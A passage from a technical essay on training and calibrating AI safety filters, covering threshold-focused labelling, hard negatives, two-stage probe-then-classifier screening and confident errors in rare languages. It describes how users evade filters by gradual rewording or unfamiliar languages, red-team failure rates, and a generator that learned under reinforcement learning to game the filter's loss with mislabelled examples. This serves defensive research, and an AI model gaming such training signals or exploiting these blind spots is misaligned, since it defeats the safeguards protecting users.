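1. Label a random seed set from real traffic, perhaps 1,000 outputs. If only 1% of traffic is harmful, a purely random set would contain about ten harmful examples, so sample high-scoring outputs at a higher rate and record the rate for every output.

2. Use the seed set to convert scores into probabilities, then find the score at which the cost formula, the budget or the review capacity puts the threshold. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the seed set. If the threshold moves a lot, the next batch has to cover the whole range in which it might lie.

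3. Choose a targeted batch from outputs whose plausible probabilities include the threshold and extend beyond the tolerance on both sides. Favour those on which several trained models disagree, and limit the number from any one topic so that the batch doesn't fill up with near-copies. Get several labels for a small part of the batch to measure disagreement among labellers.

4. In every round, spend a fixed share of the labels, such as a fifth, on a random audit batch that ignores the scores. Keep it out of the training data. It gives an honest estimate of the overall error rate and a chance of finding serious errors that targeted sampling never sees.

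5. Correct for the sampling rates, retrain the model and estimate the threshold again. The new model will place different outputs near the threshold, so choose the next targeted batch with its scores instead of the old ones.

6. Stop when another round would cost more than the mistakes it could prevent. Vatsa and Eiers keep adding data until no new situations appear and the estimated probabilities stop changing, but an estimate can go on changing without affecting any decision. A better guide is the regret that remains. If each doubling of the labels halves the variance of the errors near the threshold, and with it the regret, a filter that makes 16 avoidable mistakes per 10,000 outputs would make 8 after the first doubling and 4 after the second. For a filter that screens a million outputs a month, the second doubling prevents 400 mistakes a month. For one that screens 10,000, it prevents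 4.

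## Training safety filters on borderline cases

Accuracy near the threshold matters more for a safety filter than for most classifiers, because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful prompts and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the prompts it blocks are harmful.

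| Harm caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Right blocks per million prompts | Wrong blocks per million prompts | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 95 | 2,500 | 3.7% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

As in rejection sampling, the odds that a blocked item is harmful equal the odds of harm in the overall traffic multiplied by the ratio of two rates, the share of harmful items blocked and the share of harmless items blocked. For a filter that blocks 95% of harmful items and 0.5% of harmless ones, that ratio is 190. Blocking all the harmful items would raise it only to 200, while blocking a tenth as many harmless items would raise it to 1,900.

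The 5,000 wrongly blocked prompts are the harmless ones with the highest harm scores. More accurate scores for the other 99.5% of harmless traffic would not change any decisions. Someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would be wrongly blocked about once every ten days at a false-reject rate of 0.5%, and about once every hundred days at 0.05%. Even at the higher rate, the filter may be worth having if a missed harmful prompt is more than about 53 times as bad as a false reject.

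Common measures of average performance barely reflect any of this. The filter decides correctly on 99.5% of prompts, but a filter that blocked nothing would be correct on 99.99%. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, the original filter has an F1 score of 0.972 out of 1, and cutting its false rejects by 90% raises the score only to 0.974.

Updating a safety filter can greatly change how often it intervenes. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) that Anthropic adjusted the classifiers that screen biology questions to its Claude Fable 5 model. In Anthropic's own tests, 85% fewer biology questions triggered a downgraded service after the update. If the new classifiers still catch every harmful question the old ones caught, at least 85% of the earlier interventions were false rejects. The article doesn't report how many harmful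 questions the classifiers missed, so some of the drop could come from a laxer threshold.

### Finding borderline prompts

The most direct method is to have experts write or collect borderline cases. Kramár and colleagues used "hard negatives" for their cyberattack filters. These are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of the hard negatives. The probe the team selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts and 6.7% of the hard negatives, at a threshold set beforehand on other data.

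However, prompts that look borderline to an expert don't necessarily cause most of the false rejects. If such security questions made up 1% of harmless traffic, then for every 100,000 harmless prompts, the probe would wrongly flag about 67 security questions and about 690 ordinary prompts. The team accounted for this when setting the threshold by counting an error rate on ordinary prompts 25 times as much as the same rate on hard negatives.

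Developers can also create borderline cases. *SafetyPairs* (2025) turns an unsafe image into a safe one by changing only the feature that breaks the safety policy. Adding the safe versions to training sets of 2 to 32 images per class helped simple classifiers generalise to new images. With so few examples, a classifier could otherwise learn to associate harm with an irrelevant background.

A third method finds borderline examples by looking for inconsistency in the filter's own verdicts. Some filters are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Because they sample their words at random, the verdict can change from one run to the next. *GuardReasoner* (2025) treats an example as close to the decision boundary if repeated runs give both right and wrong verdicts. To find more varied examples, it also collects verdicts from models trained on different parts of the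 data. It then gives more weight in training to examples with more wrong verdicts.

Repeated verdicts are only a rough measure of which prompts are borderline. Suppose a filter gives four independent verdicts on each prompt. Two or three of them will be correct 62.5% of the time if each verdict has a 50% chance of being correct, and 34% of the time if each has a 90% chance. A group of prompts chosen for having two or three correct verdicts therefore includes many that the filter usually gets right.

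The method also assumes a threshold near one half, because a filter is most inconsistent when its chance of answering "harmful" is about 0.5. A developer who needs very few false rejects may block only when that chance is above 0.9. Near that threshold, four runs on the same prompt all give the same verdict about 66% of the time. For this developer, the probability the filter assigns to each answer is a better guide to which prompts are borderline than a handful of sampled verdicts.

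### Oversampling, repairing and discarding hard cases

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a safety filter, using the written reasoning of a much larger model. They then sampled four verdicts from the filter for each example in WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset. The filter was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They added extra copies of the examples it got right two or three times to the training set and trained it for a second round. Leaving out examples with at most one right verdict avoids many that are mislabelled.

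In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sampled three verdicts per example from their 4-billion-parameter filter and skipped the examples it got right every time. For examples with mixed verdicts, they used DPO, with the filter's correct outputs as the preferred responses and its wrong outputs as the rejected ones. This use of DPO needs at least one correct output, so it can't be applied to examples the filter always gets wrong. For those, they trained the filter on a correct answer with written reasoning.

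Training heavily on examples that a filter always gets wrong is risky if the labels are unreliable. Liu and colleagues first checked their labels. Where a language model disagreed with an original label, they ran it three more times. If all three runs agreed on a new label, experts reviewed it. If the runs were split, they labeled the example "borderline". Borderline examples made up 5.5% of the final 811,897 examples.

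In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter filter, then selected examples by their loss. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors and kept those among the rest whose loss was above average. They used this selection to train a larger language model rather than the filter itself, and the larger model wrote 10,000 new examples for the filter to learn from.

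| Training step | Test | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedhar and colleagues, extra copies of inconsistent cases | Average of nine safety tests | 0.841 | 0.848 |
| The same | Custom safety policies | 0.878 | 0.875 |
| Liu and colleagues, repair of cases always wrong | Average over 17 tests | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| The same, then DPO on inconsistent cases | Average over 17 tests | 0.864 | 0.878 |
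| Ilin and colleagues, new examples modelled on hard cases | ToxicChat | 0.686 | 0.572 |
| The same | OpenAI Moderation | 0.595 | 0.615 |
| The same | HarmBench | 0.839 | 0.874 |
| The same | WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 |

None of the three studies held the false-reject rate fixed. F1 depends on the operating point, which training can shift, so a higher F1 could mean that the filter separates harmful from harmless text better or only that it has become stricter or laxer.

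The gain in Sreedhar and colleagues' study was small, at 0.007 on the safety tests, where repeated runs of the same filter typically varied by up to 0.005. The team did not compare it with a second round of training on randomly chosen examples, so part of the gain could come from the extra training. A separate version of the filter reached 0.846 to 0.847 without special treatment of hard cases, because it had learned to answer both with and without written reasoning. However, a filter trained on 5,000 random examples did as well as one trained on the full dataset, which suggests that more ordinary examples would not have helped.

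Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples made the filter worse. The best attempt lowered average F1 by 1.1%, gaining 1% on one test and losing 1% to 2% on the others. Sreedhar and colleagues note that they did not try DPO on difficult examples, and DPO was the step that gave Liu and colleagues their largest gain.

Individual test scores show what may have happened in Liu and colleagues' two steps.

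| Test | Before | After repair of cases always wrong | After DPO on inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |
| XSTest | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| Aegis | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.915 |
| Sorry-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |

The repair step raised the score on Aegis and lowered it on ToxicChat. Switching Qwen3Guard from loose to strict mode, which changes only its threshold, had the same effect on those two tests. The repair may therefore have mostly made the filter stricter. That would also explain the drop on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. DPO then raised all four scores, which a change of threshold alone is less likely to do. But the filter still scored slightly lower on ToxicChat and XSTest than it had before the repair, so its developers can't assume that it now wrongly blocks fewer harmless prompts.

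The comparison with other filters is also less clear than it looks. Liu and colleagues report an average prompt score of 0.886 for their filter and 0.852 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and say they used each competing filter's best setting on each test. But they give Qwen3Guard 0.617 on ToxicChat, where the Qwen team reported 0.828 for its largest model in loose mode. If both teams used the same test, substituting the higher score would raise Qwen3Guard's average to 0.873 and remove more than half of the gap.

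Ilin and colleagues' ToxicChat result shows most directly why the threshold needs resetting after such training. F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.572, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines results from all thresholds, rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The filter had become better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its decisions at the threshold in use got worse. Selecting examples by loss depends partly on their labels, which can shift every score, and a new threshold might have raised F1 above its original value.

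In further rounds, the team used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model for writing examples that were hard for the filter to classify. The larger model learned to write safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones and the reverse, because a wrong label guarantees a high loss. After two rounds, the filter's F1 on ToxicChat had dropped to 0.470 and its area under the curve to 0.694. A developer who searches for the hardest examples without checking their labels will tend to find mislabeled ones first.

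### Coverage and easy examples

Other choices about training data had larger effects than the difficulty of the examples. In a separate experiment, Ilin and colleagues kept only the synthetic examples that most resembled real ToxicChat prompts. Training on these instead of a million unfiltered examples raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77 and the area under the curve from 0.56 to 0.79. Because the area under the curve also rose, a shifted threshold can't fully explain the gain in F1.

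In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) improved a filter with only 1,000 basic cases, sampled to include both clear and difficult ones. They rewrote each case in several formats, such as a single prompt, a long conversation and a log of an AI agent using tools. Average F1 rose by 45 points out of 100 on three tests with formats or policies absent from the filter's training, and fell by only 0.35 points on standard tests of prompts and responses. The experiment did not isolate the effect of mixing clear and difficult cases, but the size of the gain suggests that having no training in a format hurts a filter more than imprecision near its threshold.

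Experiments on images give a reason to keep easy examples, and perhaps to favour them. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly small changes to each training image would affect a network's loss, averaged over training. The easy images, those with low values, were typical of their class and far from the boundary between classes. The paper compared networks trained on the easiest 60% of images with networks trained on a random 60%, measuring accuracy on ordinary test images and on images slightly altered to cause mistakes.

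| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest 60% | 89.6% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random 60% | 93.3% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Easiest 60% | 72.0% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random 60% | 73.8% | 24.5% |

Ramesh and colleagues explain that a network bends its decision boundary to fit hard images, which leaves the boundary close to other images too. A small alteration can then move one of those images across it. People can similarly reword a harmful request until it passes a safety filter, so extra training on borderline prompts could make evasion easier even as it improves the filter's decisions on ordinary traffic.

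The analogy is limited because changing a few words is unlike changing thousands of pixels by a tiny amount, and because the experiment removed hard images while the filter studies added hard examples. The advantage also depended on the amount of data. With 20% of CIFAR-10, training on the easiest images gave lower accuracy than training on random ones on both tests. The error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose by more than half, from 6.7% to 10.4%, which few filter developers could accept when nearly all their traffic is ordinary. When training already included altered images, though, the easiest 60% did better than a random 60% on both tests. Developers who oversample borderline prompts should at least test the resulting filter against deliberate evasion.

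### A cheap check followed by a costly one

Developers can also spend computing power on borderline cases while the filter is running, as Kramár and colleagues do when they pass unclear prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the cheap first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Anthropic's second paper on *Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes two versions of such a system. In the first, the initial check was a small language model that used a third as much compute as the second check and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about $0.43\,c_2$, more than three-quarters of it used by the first check. The second version replaced the small model with a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects, which adds almost no compute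 because those activations already exist. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduced average compute to about $0.055\,c_2$, an eighth of that in the first version.

The paper compares both versions with two earlier designs. The oldest checks prompts and replies separately. The "exchange classifier" reads each reply together with its prompt, so it is harder to bypass but takes more compute. The last column shows how many serious failures red-teamers, people hired to get past the filters, found per 100,000 attempts.

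| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Small model, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, partly because the language model in its second stage is newer and needs less compute. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* of 2025 added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model. If the old system in the table added about the same, the new one adds less than 1%.

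The evidence on errors is weaker. With thresholds set on newer data, the old design in the table refused only 0.073%, so the second stage can't account for most of the improvement on the original filters' 0.38 percentage points. The failure rates are based on only 13 failures for the oldest system and one for the newest. If the newest system failed at the oldest's rate, we would expect about 3.7 failures in its 198,000 attempts, and it would have one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

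These refusal rates come from real traffic at the thresholds in use, unlike the F1 scores from the training studies. In a million exchanges, the final system's probe would send 55,000 to the next stage, and the system would refuse 500. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have led to 110 times as many refusals. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the 500 refusals would be correct, so even with this system, most refusals would be of harmless requests.

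### Where each check needs to be accurate

When a language model rechecks the exchanges a probe flags, a false alarm by the probe no longer means a refusal, so precision around the probe's threshold matters less. But a miss by the probe is final, because the language model never receives the exchange. If the probe lets through 5% of harmful exchanges, the system can catch at most 95%, however good the language model is.

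Anthropic also weighted the probe's training loss to match how the filter makes decisions. The probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes, and a single high enough score stops the reply. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, so the harmless opening of a harmful reply is also labelled "harmful". If an equal number of harmless replies began the same way, an ordinary loss would push the score for that opening towards one half.

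The weighted loss instead weights each token in proportion to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is its log-odds of harm. A token with log-odds of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with log-odds of −3. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the passages that look harmful and largely ignores the opening. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens, which could cause a false reject.

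The team tested the weighted loss at thresholds that refused 0.1% of a public set of ordinary chats. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe did better with the weighted loss than without it, and better still when the score was also averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens. With both changes, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This is stronger evidence for weighting than a rise in average F1 would be, because the false-reject rate stayed the same. However, the weights favour high scores rather than peaking at the threshold. At the same 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary chats, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, which is one reason to have a second check.

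A second check helps only if it is more accurate than the first on the cases it receives. Kramár and colleagues' results show that using a larger model doesn't guarantee this. On single security prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe both missed 8.6% of attacks, but Flash wrongly flagged about twice as many of the hard negatives. In longer conversations, Flash missed 13.5% of attacks and the probe missed 26.3%, though Flash raised more false alarms. Passing more prompts to Flash first lowered the combined error, then raised it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more than Flash, was a worse second check at every level of spending.

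OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* similarly warns that models that reason from a written safety policy can be slow and expensive, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning increased the time per verdict by 171%. In their filter that could answer with or without reasoning, reasoning made almost no difference on the standard safety tests (0.846 with it and 0.847 without) but raised F1 on custom policies from 0.855 to 0.868. A developer could therefore turn reasoning on only when a customer's policy differs from the one in the training data.

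Choosing what to review also requires reliable scores. Every public filter that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error of more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format. Such a filter may be confident and wrong, and a system that reviews only doubtful cases would then skip the ones that most need review. OpenAI avoids part of this problem in its biology safeguards. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first classifier only decides whether the content is about biology, which is easier than judging harm. More harmless exchanges reach the second check as a result.

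Doubtful cases can also get a milder response than a refusal. *InGuard* (2026), a filter for image generators, grades prompts as unsafe, risky or benign. It blocks unsafe prompts and adjusts risky ones so that the generator produces a safe image close to the original request. The test set includes harmless prompts written to be close to a risk category, such as descriptions of characters that look like protected ones. Across five image generators, InGuard interfered with 57.5% to 73.5% fewer benign requests than a conventional filter and was at least as safe. The two filters differ in both classifier and response, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the benefit.

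Training on borderline cases could be combined with two-stage screening. The second check receives only the few per cent of exchanges that the first flags as suspicious, so it could be trained mostly on such exchanges, with a random sample of other traffic in case the first check changes. Anthropic instead trained both checks of its earlier two-stage system with its standard procedure, and it lists synthetic examples aimed at the intended decision boundary as future work.

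## When errors far from the threshold do the damage

According to Vatsa and Eiers' proposition, an error adds regret only if a threshold lies between the estimated and the true probability. But a developer sees only the estimate, so can't tell whether it does. Suppose a filter that learned mostly from English text gives a prompt in Khmer a 0.02 probability of harm when the true probability is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter lets the prompt through. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting each count as one mistake, the regret is $2 \times |0.95-0.5| = 0.9$ expected mistakes. That is more than 20 times the regret of accepting an output whose true probability of harm is 0.52.

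The proposition still holds, because the threshold lies between 0.02 and 0.95. The problem is using the score to decide which outputs are close to the threshold. A developer who labels only prompts that score between 0.4 and 0.6 will never label this one, and a training loss that gives more weight to scores near the threshold will give it almost none.

### How few misses it takes

In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with errors of 0.04, about 400 flipped decisions caused 16 extra mistakes, and halving the errors prevented 12 of those mistakes. If the traffic also contains 20 prompts like the Khmer one, those 20 cause 18 extra mistakes, more than all the flips did.

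| Confident misses per 10,000 outputs | Extra mistakes they cause | Prevented by correcting half of them | Prevented by halving the small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 20 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 12 |

If a filter's errors are all small, its developer should improve its accuracy near the threshold. If a few errors are very large, the right choice depends on how many there are and how hard they are to find. With a strict filter, it takes fewer of these misses to outweigh the small errors. When a false accept is 19 times as bad as a false reject, the threshold is 0.05 and each miss does as much harm as 18 false rejects. All the small errors together do as much harm as 160 false rejects, so nine misses outweigh them, compared with 18 misses at a threshold of 0.5.

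The 20 misses raise average absolute error only from 0.040 to 0.042, but they double average squared error, from 0.0016 to 0.0033. The developer can therefore detect them with a standard loss, but only if the test data contain some of these prompts.

### Confident errors in real filters

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, call a model's confident mistakes "unknown unknowns" and the mistakes it makes when unsure "known unknowns". Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, trace many unknown unknowns to differences between the training data and the cases the model is used on. In their example, a classifier is trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use only colour and then confidently label a white dog a cat.

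Even a well-calibrated filter makes some confident mistakes. If it gives 10,000 prompts a score of 0.02, about 200 of them will be harmful. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that a search should look for overconfidence, meaning more mistakes than the stated confidence predicts, rather than for individual confident mistakes. Pooling all prompts can still hide a problem. The 200 harmful prompts could include nearly every prompt in one language, which would make the filter useless in that language even though it is calibrated on average.

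Safety filters do make such mistakes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes three filters with thresholds between 0.13 and 0.80. The largest, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, caught all 100 harmful statements in its test. But each filter scored some statements in a set of 10,000 harmful ones at 0.07 or less. These results are compatible because a filter that misses none of 100 could still miss up to about 3%, or 300 in 10,000. A language model generated the statements, so some of the apparent misses may be harmless statements wrongly labeled as harmful.

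In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measure how often filters are wrong with more than 90% confidence, and compare filters on squared error and log loss. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has an average squared error of 0.127 and an average log loss of 1.69, while most other filters with a squared error between 0.10 and 0.14 have a log loss between 0.35 and 0.52. Squared error can't exceed 1 on any example, but log loss has no upper limit, so its high log loss suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some of its mistakes with extreme confidence.

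Lek and colleagues reduced such mistakes without selecting particular examples. Most filters read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe", which they can often do from a few suspicious words. The new filter hides parts of the text and compares how well it can fill them in given the label "safe" and given the label "unsafe". It had the lowest log loss of the 13 filters tested, 0.33, and its average F1 of 84.9 was about equal to the best competitor's 84.8. In its usual setting, it processes the text six times for each verdict. It also uses a different base model from its competitors, which may explain part of the difference.

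### Searching for confident errors

Random checks find few of these mistakes when harm is rare. Attenberg and colleagues consider a web page filter that misclassifies 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. If one page in 1,000 is hateful, reviewers have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page the filter missed, along with about 1,000 false alarms.

The team therefore paid people to find pages that the filter would misclassify, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that grew with the filter's confidence in its wrong answer. In an early version, participants mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter flagged, because those were easier to find than harmful pages it missed, so the team made the two kinds of error separate tasks. In the final version, 27% of the submissions for the hate-speech filter were real errors, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across the filter's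 scores. For an adult-content filter, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that participants found, the filter was 100% confident that the page was harmless.

Attenberg and colleagues also trained new models on the errors. A model trained on some of the errors players found did well on the rest, so those errors shared patterns. But it did poorly on the errors from the sample, most of which lay near the threshold, and a model trained on the sample did poorly on the errors players found. A developer therefore can't rely on labels near the threshold to correct confident errors elsewhere.

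Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search with a program that groups a model's confident predictions by similarity in content and confidence. A person labels one case from each group, and the program then returns more often to the groups where mistakes have turned up. With 20% of the confident predictions labelled, this method did better on photographs of cats and dogs than labelling random cases or the least confident ones. It works only if the mistakes cluster and the features used for grouping can tell the clusters apart.

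Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that such a program keeps returning near-copies, such as one tabby cat after another. They instead score a search by how much of the test data resembles the mistakes it finds. Their method scored 24% to 46% higher than the earlier program on four datasets. It reached 48% to 74% of the score of a search given the location of every mistake in advance.

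These comparisons depend heavily on the measure. The earlier program did worse on Bansal and Weld's measure than simply labelling the least confident cases. When Maurer and Bennette repeated the comparison with the same measure and datasets, labelling the least confident cases also beat Bansal and Weld's own method.

Maurer and Bennette then counted the mistakes each method found and divided that count by the number expected from the model's stated confidence. Each search could label up to 100 predictions, all with confidence above 0.65. This is the closest test of whether the worst errors lie near the threshold.

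| Task | Missing from the training data | Where overconfidence was greatest | Result of labelling the least confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective or subjective sentences about films | A group of objective sentences | Close to the 0.65 cut-off | As good as the other methods |
| Positive or negative sentences about films | A group of negative sentences | Mostly close to the cut-off | As good as the other methods |
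| Positive or negative product reviews | Book reviews (the model learned from electronics) | Far above the cut-off | Worse than Maurer and Bennette's method |
| Cats or dogs | Black cats | Far above the cut-off | Worse, by a factor of 1.6 |

Looking near the threshold worked well in two cases and poorly in the other two, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which kind they had. All four datasets had gaps by design, so the results don't show how common such gaps are.

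People and programs can also look for confident errors together. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* first derives simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, then shows people a rule and challenges them to come up with an example that contradicts it.

Once confident errors are found, targeted retraining can remove some of them. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) showed such errors to people or to GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked for a likely cause. One suggestion was that a model understood "sad" but failed on rarer words such as "dejected". The people or GPT-3.5 then wrote training examples for that weakness and others they suspected. Retraining with these examples, which added about 2% to the training data, reduced confident errors by 22% with GPT-3.5's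 examples and 16% with people's, so about four-fifths remained. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and GPT-3.5's examples were more than ten times cheaper than people's.

### When the threshold, the inputs or the users change

An error that is harmless today can do damage if the threshold moves, as happened with the straight line fitted near one threshold. At a threshold of 0.48, the smallest filter in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, built on the BERT language model, caught 86 of 100 harmful statements and wrongly flagged 6 of 100 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 caught the other 14 harmful statements but wrongly flagged 53 more harmless ones, so accuracy fell from 90% to 70.5%. A third of the test statements scored between the two thresholds. How well the filter told those statements apart made no difference at 0.48, but at 0.13 its usefulness depends on separating the 53 harmless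 ones from the 14 harmful ones.

A new mix of inputs can have the same effect without any change to the filter. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three language models harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of them in ten languages that are common on the web, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there, including Khmer, Swahili and Yoruba. The models had no separate filter, but the team could read a harm score from each model's internal activations. In the six rare languages, this score still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones, but harmful requests scored lower than in the common languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

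Errors like these can take little data to correct. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold for the harm score. With Gemma, a classifier given examples from one rare language worked almost as well on the others, with an average F1 of 0.912 on the same language and 0.908 on the others. With Llama, F1 fell from 0.804 on the same language to 0.628 on the others.

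Changing the threshold can't help when the ranking is poor. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful messages and harmless ones that look like them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system's ranking scored below the accuracy of individual native speakers. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

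The direction of the error varies too. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of a set of harmful prompts in English and 50% in Arabic. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that in African languages, the Llama Guard filters and WildGuard tend to miss harm, while other filters tend to flag too much. Making filters stricter in every unfamiliar language would therefore improve some and worsen others. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting a separate threshold for each language and planning human review based on the share of cases in each language that go to reviewers. If that share is high, the developer should collect more training data instead of lowering the standard. The method needs a program to identify the language, and such programs are less reliable for rare languages.

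People who want to get past a filter also shift the mix of inputs towards the filter's mistakes. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 harmful prompts a day and misses the 2% that are of an unfamiliar kind. If a third of the other senders learn which kind gets through and switch to it, the number of misses rises from 20 to almost 350. Feedback helps people find these mistakes. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg and colleagues showed players the filter's verdict immediately, because without it the players couldn't tell whether they were succeeding. A language model trained against a filter or a reward model gets similar feedback, which is why the important region of a reward model's scores moves during reinforcement learning.

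Adaptation can also make accuracy near the threshold more important. Someone who rewords a blocked prompt a little at a time may stop as soon as it passes, which leaves its score just on the accepted side. A developer who sees many such prompts has good reason to label cases near the threshold, but one whose users have found a blind spot needs to look for errors farther from it.

### What the remedies cost

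Random audits find errors that the scores hide, but they leave fewer labels for outputs near the threshold. Suppose a developer has 5,000 labels, and using all of them near the threshold would leave the 16 extra mistakes of the earlier example. If regret there is inversely proportional to the number of labels, moving 1,000 of them to a random audit raises the number of extra mistakes to 20. When one output in 500 is a confident miss, the audit has an 86% chance of including at least one. The audit is worth the four extra mistakes if the developer can then correct about a quarter of all the misses. When only one output in 10,000 is a confident miss, the chance falls to 10%. The audit would then not be worthwhile unless that miss was far more harmful than an ordinary mistake, although the same labels also help to set the threshold and estimate the error rate.

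An audit finds more errors if the developer samples separately by language, topic or format. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are in Khmer and 20 of those are confident misses, a developer who labels 50 of the Khmer prompts will find about ten of the misses. Labelling 50 prompts chosen at random from the full set gives only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. But the developer needs labellers who read Khmer, and has to guess which divisions matter.

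Another remedy is to measure closeness by the range of plausible probabilities instead of by the score alone, as the labelling procedure already does. A prompt that scores 0.02 can then count as close to a threshold of 0.5 if its range is wide. If the range comes from ten separately trained models, training them and scoring the candidates takes about ten times as much computation. The models could also all make the same mistake. For example, ten classifiers that have never seen a white dog could all rely on colour and agree on the wrong answer. Distance from the training data is another possible sign of uncertainty, but in Lakkaraju and colleagues' test on photographs, choosing the images least like the training images did worse than their search by groups.

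A minimum weight on every example keeps confident misses from losing all influence on training, but how much it helps depends on how it is applied. With the loss centred on 0.25 and Sharma's minimum weight of 1 at every threshold, a harmful example that scores 0.02 gets a gradient about 50 times weaker than under log loss. If the developer instead multiplies log loss by a weight of at least, say, 0.2, and treats that weight as a constant in each update, the gradient is only five times weaker.

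This minimum weight reduces the emphasis on examples near the threshold. If a tenth of the examples lie near it with a weight of 1, and the rest have a weight of 0.2, the near examples receive 36% of the total weight. Without a minimum they could receive nearly all of it, and with equal weights they would receive 10%. The minimum also gives wrong labels more influence, because a harmless example labelled harmful looks just like a confident miss. Ilin and colleagues discarded the examples with the highest loss, which takes less work than checking their labels but can also remove real misses. A minimum weight can't help with a kind of prompt that is absent from the training data until the developer finds and labels some examples.

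## Measuring accuracy at the threshold

A filter can become more accurate overall and still make worse decisions at the threshold its developer uses. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested safety filters with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but at a threshold that blocked only 1% of safe text, one fine-tuned filter caught 13.8% of unsafe text with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

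Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 or 1 for both right and wrong verdicts, so a stricter threshold could no longer separate them. Na describes a reasoning filter that had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and kept only about a tenth of its catch rate at a 1% false-reject rate. The effect varies with the task. When Chegini and colleagues tested how well a model spotted false claims in answers about Covid, reasoning raised the catch rate at the same 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it to 79.2%.

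### Error rates under a limit on false rejects

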